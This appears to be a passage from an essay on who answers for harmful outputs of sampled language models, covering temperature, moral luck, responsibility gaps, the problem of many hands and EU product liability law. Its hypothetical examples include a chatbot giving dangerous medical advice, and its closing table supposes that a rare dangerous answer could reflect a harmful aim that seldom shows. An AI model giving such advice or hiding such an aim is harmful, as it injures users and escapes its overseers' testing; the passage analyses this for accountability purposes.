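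Temperature can matter just as much for short decisions. If a harmful one-token answer has odds of 1 to 9,999 at temperature 1, halving the temperature squares the odds against it, and the risk falls to about 1 in 100 million. A deployer who could make that change without any downside would need a good reason not to. But lowering the temperature isn't always safer. If the harmful answer is the most likely one, a lower temperature makes it more frequent, and at temperature 0 the model gives it every time.

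Sampling also raises a question of fairness. If a model helps decide who receives a benefit, two applicants with identical cases may get opposite decisions. An open lottery can be a fair way to share something scarce, such as places at a popular school, but a hidden lottery is different because the rejected applicant believes someone judged her case on its merits.

People can be answerable for a risk without deserving blame for it. This distinction answers the objection that almost everything people do imposes small risks on others. Car makers know that some of their customers will die on the road, and a vaccine may seriously harm one person in a million. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the distinction to people who direct AI agents. They owe an explanation first, and become open to blame only if they can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. A vaccine maker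 can usually justify the risk by pointing to the lives the vaccine saves. A company that deployed a chatbot without measuring the risk can't justify it, because it doesn't know how large the risk is.

### Two companies, one harm

Suppose two companies deploy the same model with the same settings, and each knows that 1 answer in 10,000 will contain dangerous medical advice. Each handles 10,000 conversations. One company's users come to no harm, while the other's chatbot tells a man to ignore chest pains and he dies. Most people would blame the second company more, although both knowingly took the same risk.

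Philosophers call this moral luck, a term Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in a pair of 1976 papers. Nagel considers a driver who neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the child's death, but if no child appears, he has been only slightly negligent. Yet he had no control over whether a child would appear, and we usually think people deserve blame only for what they can control. Nagel thought both judgements are deeply rooted and no easy solution would reconcile them.

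Moral luck challenges the view that companies should answer for the odds. If outcomes add to blame, the unlucky company deserves more blame than the lucky one, and blame doesn't depend on the odds alone. The best reply is to separate blame from what a company owes afterwards. Both companies showed the same regard for their users, so they deserve the same criticism for accepting the risk, but only one owes the man's family an explanation, an apology and compensation. Williams described a similar case, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander wouldn't, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing.

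This reply doesn't fully match ordinary practice. Courts punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even when the only difference is that one bullet missed. Someone who thinks the murderer deserves the harsher sentence will also think the unlucky company deserves more blame. Others defend the difference on practical grounds, because harm is easier to prove than risk and victims need recognition. Those grounds are weaker for models, since a tester can estimate the risk by drawing samples.

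The problem also matters less as the number of uses grows. With 10,000 uses, each company has a 63% chance of at least one dangerous answer, so there is a 47% chance that only one of the two will have any. With a million uses, each will have about 100, usually between 80 and 120. Chance still determines which users receive the dangerous advice, but it hardly affects the companies' records. A large provider that calls a one-in-10,000 failure bad luck is therefore describing it from the user's point of view, not its own.

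### Responsibility gaps

In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can be held responsible for the harm the machines cause. Their makers can't predict what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to hold the makers responsible, and the machines can't bear responsibility themselves.

A company can know the odds of a model's answers without predicting each one, just as an insurer can know the odds of a fire without knowing whose house will burn down. Sampling therefore doesn't by itself widen the gap in responsibility, even though a perfect understanding of the weights wouldn't reveal the next answer. A gap opens only if nobody could reasonably have known the odds, which can happen when users put a model in situations that no tester anticipated, or when a departure from its usual behavior is too rare for any practical test to detect.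 Even then, someone decided to deploy the model without knowing the odds, and that person can explain why the uncertainty was acceptable.

*Follow the Norm* (2026) lists barriers to accountability, including faults that arise from probabilistic outputs and what ethicists call the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a result, each can blame the others. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 answers with the developer's default prompt, and a deployer's instruction to sound confident raises this to once in 10,000. In a million uses, the deployer's instruction accounts for about 90 of the 100 dangerous answers. Comparing these rates lets us divide responsibility for the odds, even though nobody can say which of the 100 answers would have appeared without the instruction.

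The comparison requires information that the deployer may not have. A deployer can't read the margins directly if the provider doesn't release token probabilities, and only the developer knows the full results of its own tests. A developer that doesn't disclose a known failure rate should be held responsible both for that rate and for the deployer not knowing about it.

### Rare outputs and product liability

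The law on defective products already deals with rare failures. In 2024 the European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability doesn't depend on fault, but an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

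A product is defective if it fails to provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A single harmful output therefore doesn't prove a defect, but a product can be defective even if harmful outputs are rare. A court would consider the product's foreseeable uses and its users' needs, so a failure rate that is acceptable in a recipe generator might make a tool that suggests drug doses defective.

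Under European law, a product can also be defective because of its risk of failure. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a series of such devices has an abnormal risk of failure, a court may treat every device in the series as defective, without proof that the patient's own device would have failed. By analogy, a model with an unacceptable rate of dangerous answers would be defective for every user, though only those who suffered damage could claim compensation.

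A claimant may be unable to reproduce the sampled answer that harmed her, but the directive lets courts order the company to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The directive may also give the company a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. That defence would be hard to argue for a 1-in-10,000 failure on a common type of question, since 30,000 samples would have a 95% chance of revealing it.

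The directive would not help most people who received bad advice about an unwelcome truth. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not a broken friendship. Even when advice leads to injury, it is unclear whether a claim would succeed, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's advice is more like a newspaper column or a software malfunction.

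### What different patterns support

Moral responsibility reaches further than legal liability, and what people owe depends partly on how a model's answers vary:

| Pattern | What it supports about the model's character | What developers and deployers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Steady conduct: "tell" in 99 of 100 runs, across many questions | A firm tendency towards candour under those settings, but not that the model is committed to candour or deserves praise | Take credit or criticism for the tendency, and test again after changing the model, prompt or settings |
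| Even split: 50 "tell" and 50 "withhold" on one prompt | Competing considerations if the case is balanced, or too little regard for candour if the case is clear | Warn users that another run might give the opposite advice, and avoid using single answers to decide people's cases |
| Rare departure: one dangerous answer in 10,000 | Very little without other evidence, since it could be a slip or a harmful aim that seldom shows | Multiply the rate by the number of uses, then reduce the risk or justify it, and compensate people it harms |
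| Shift with context: "tell" rises from 80% to 95% when the friend asks for honesty | Sensitivity to reasons if the relevant detail causes the change, but not if the order of the options does | Test the contexts that users will meet, with the deployer answering for any that its own instructions create |
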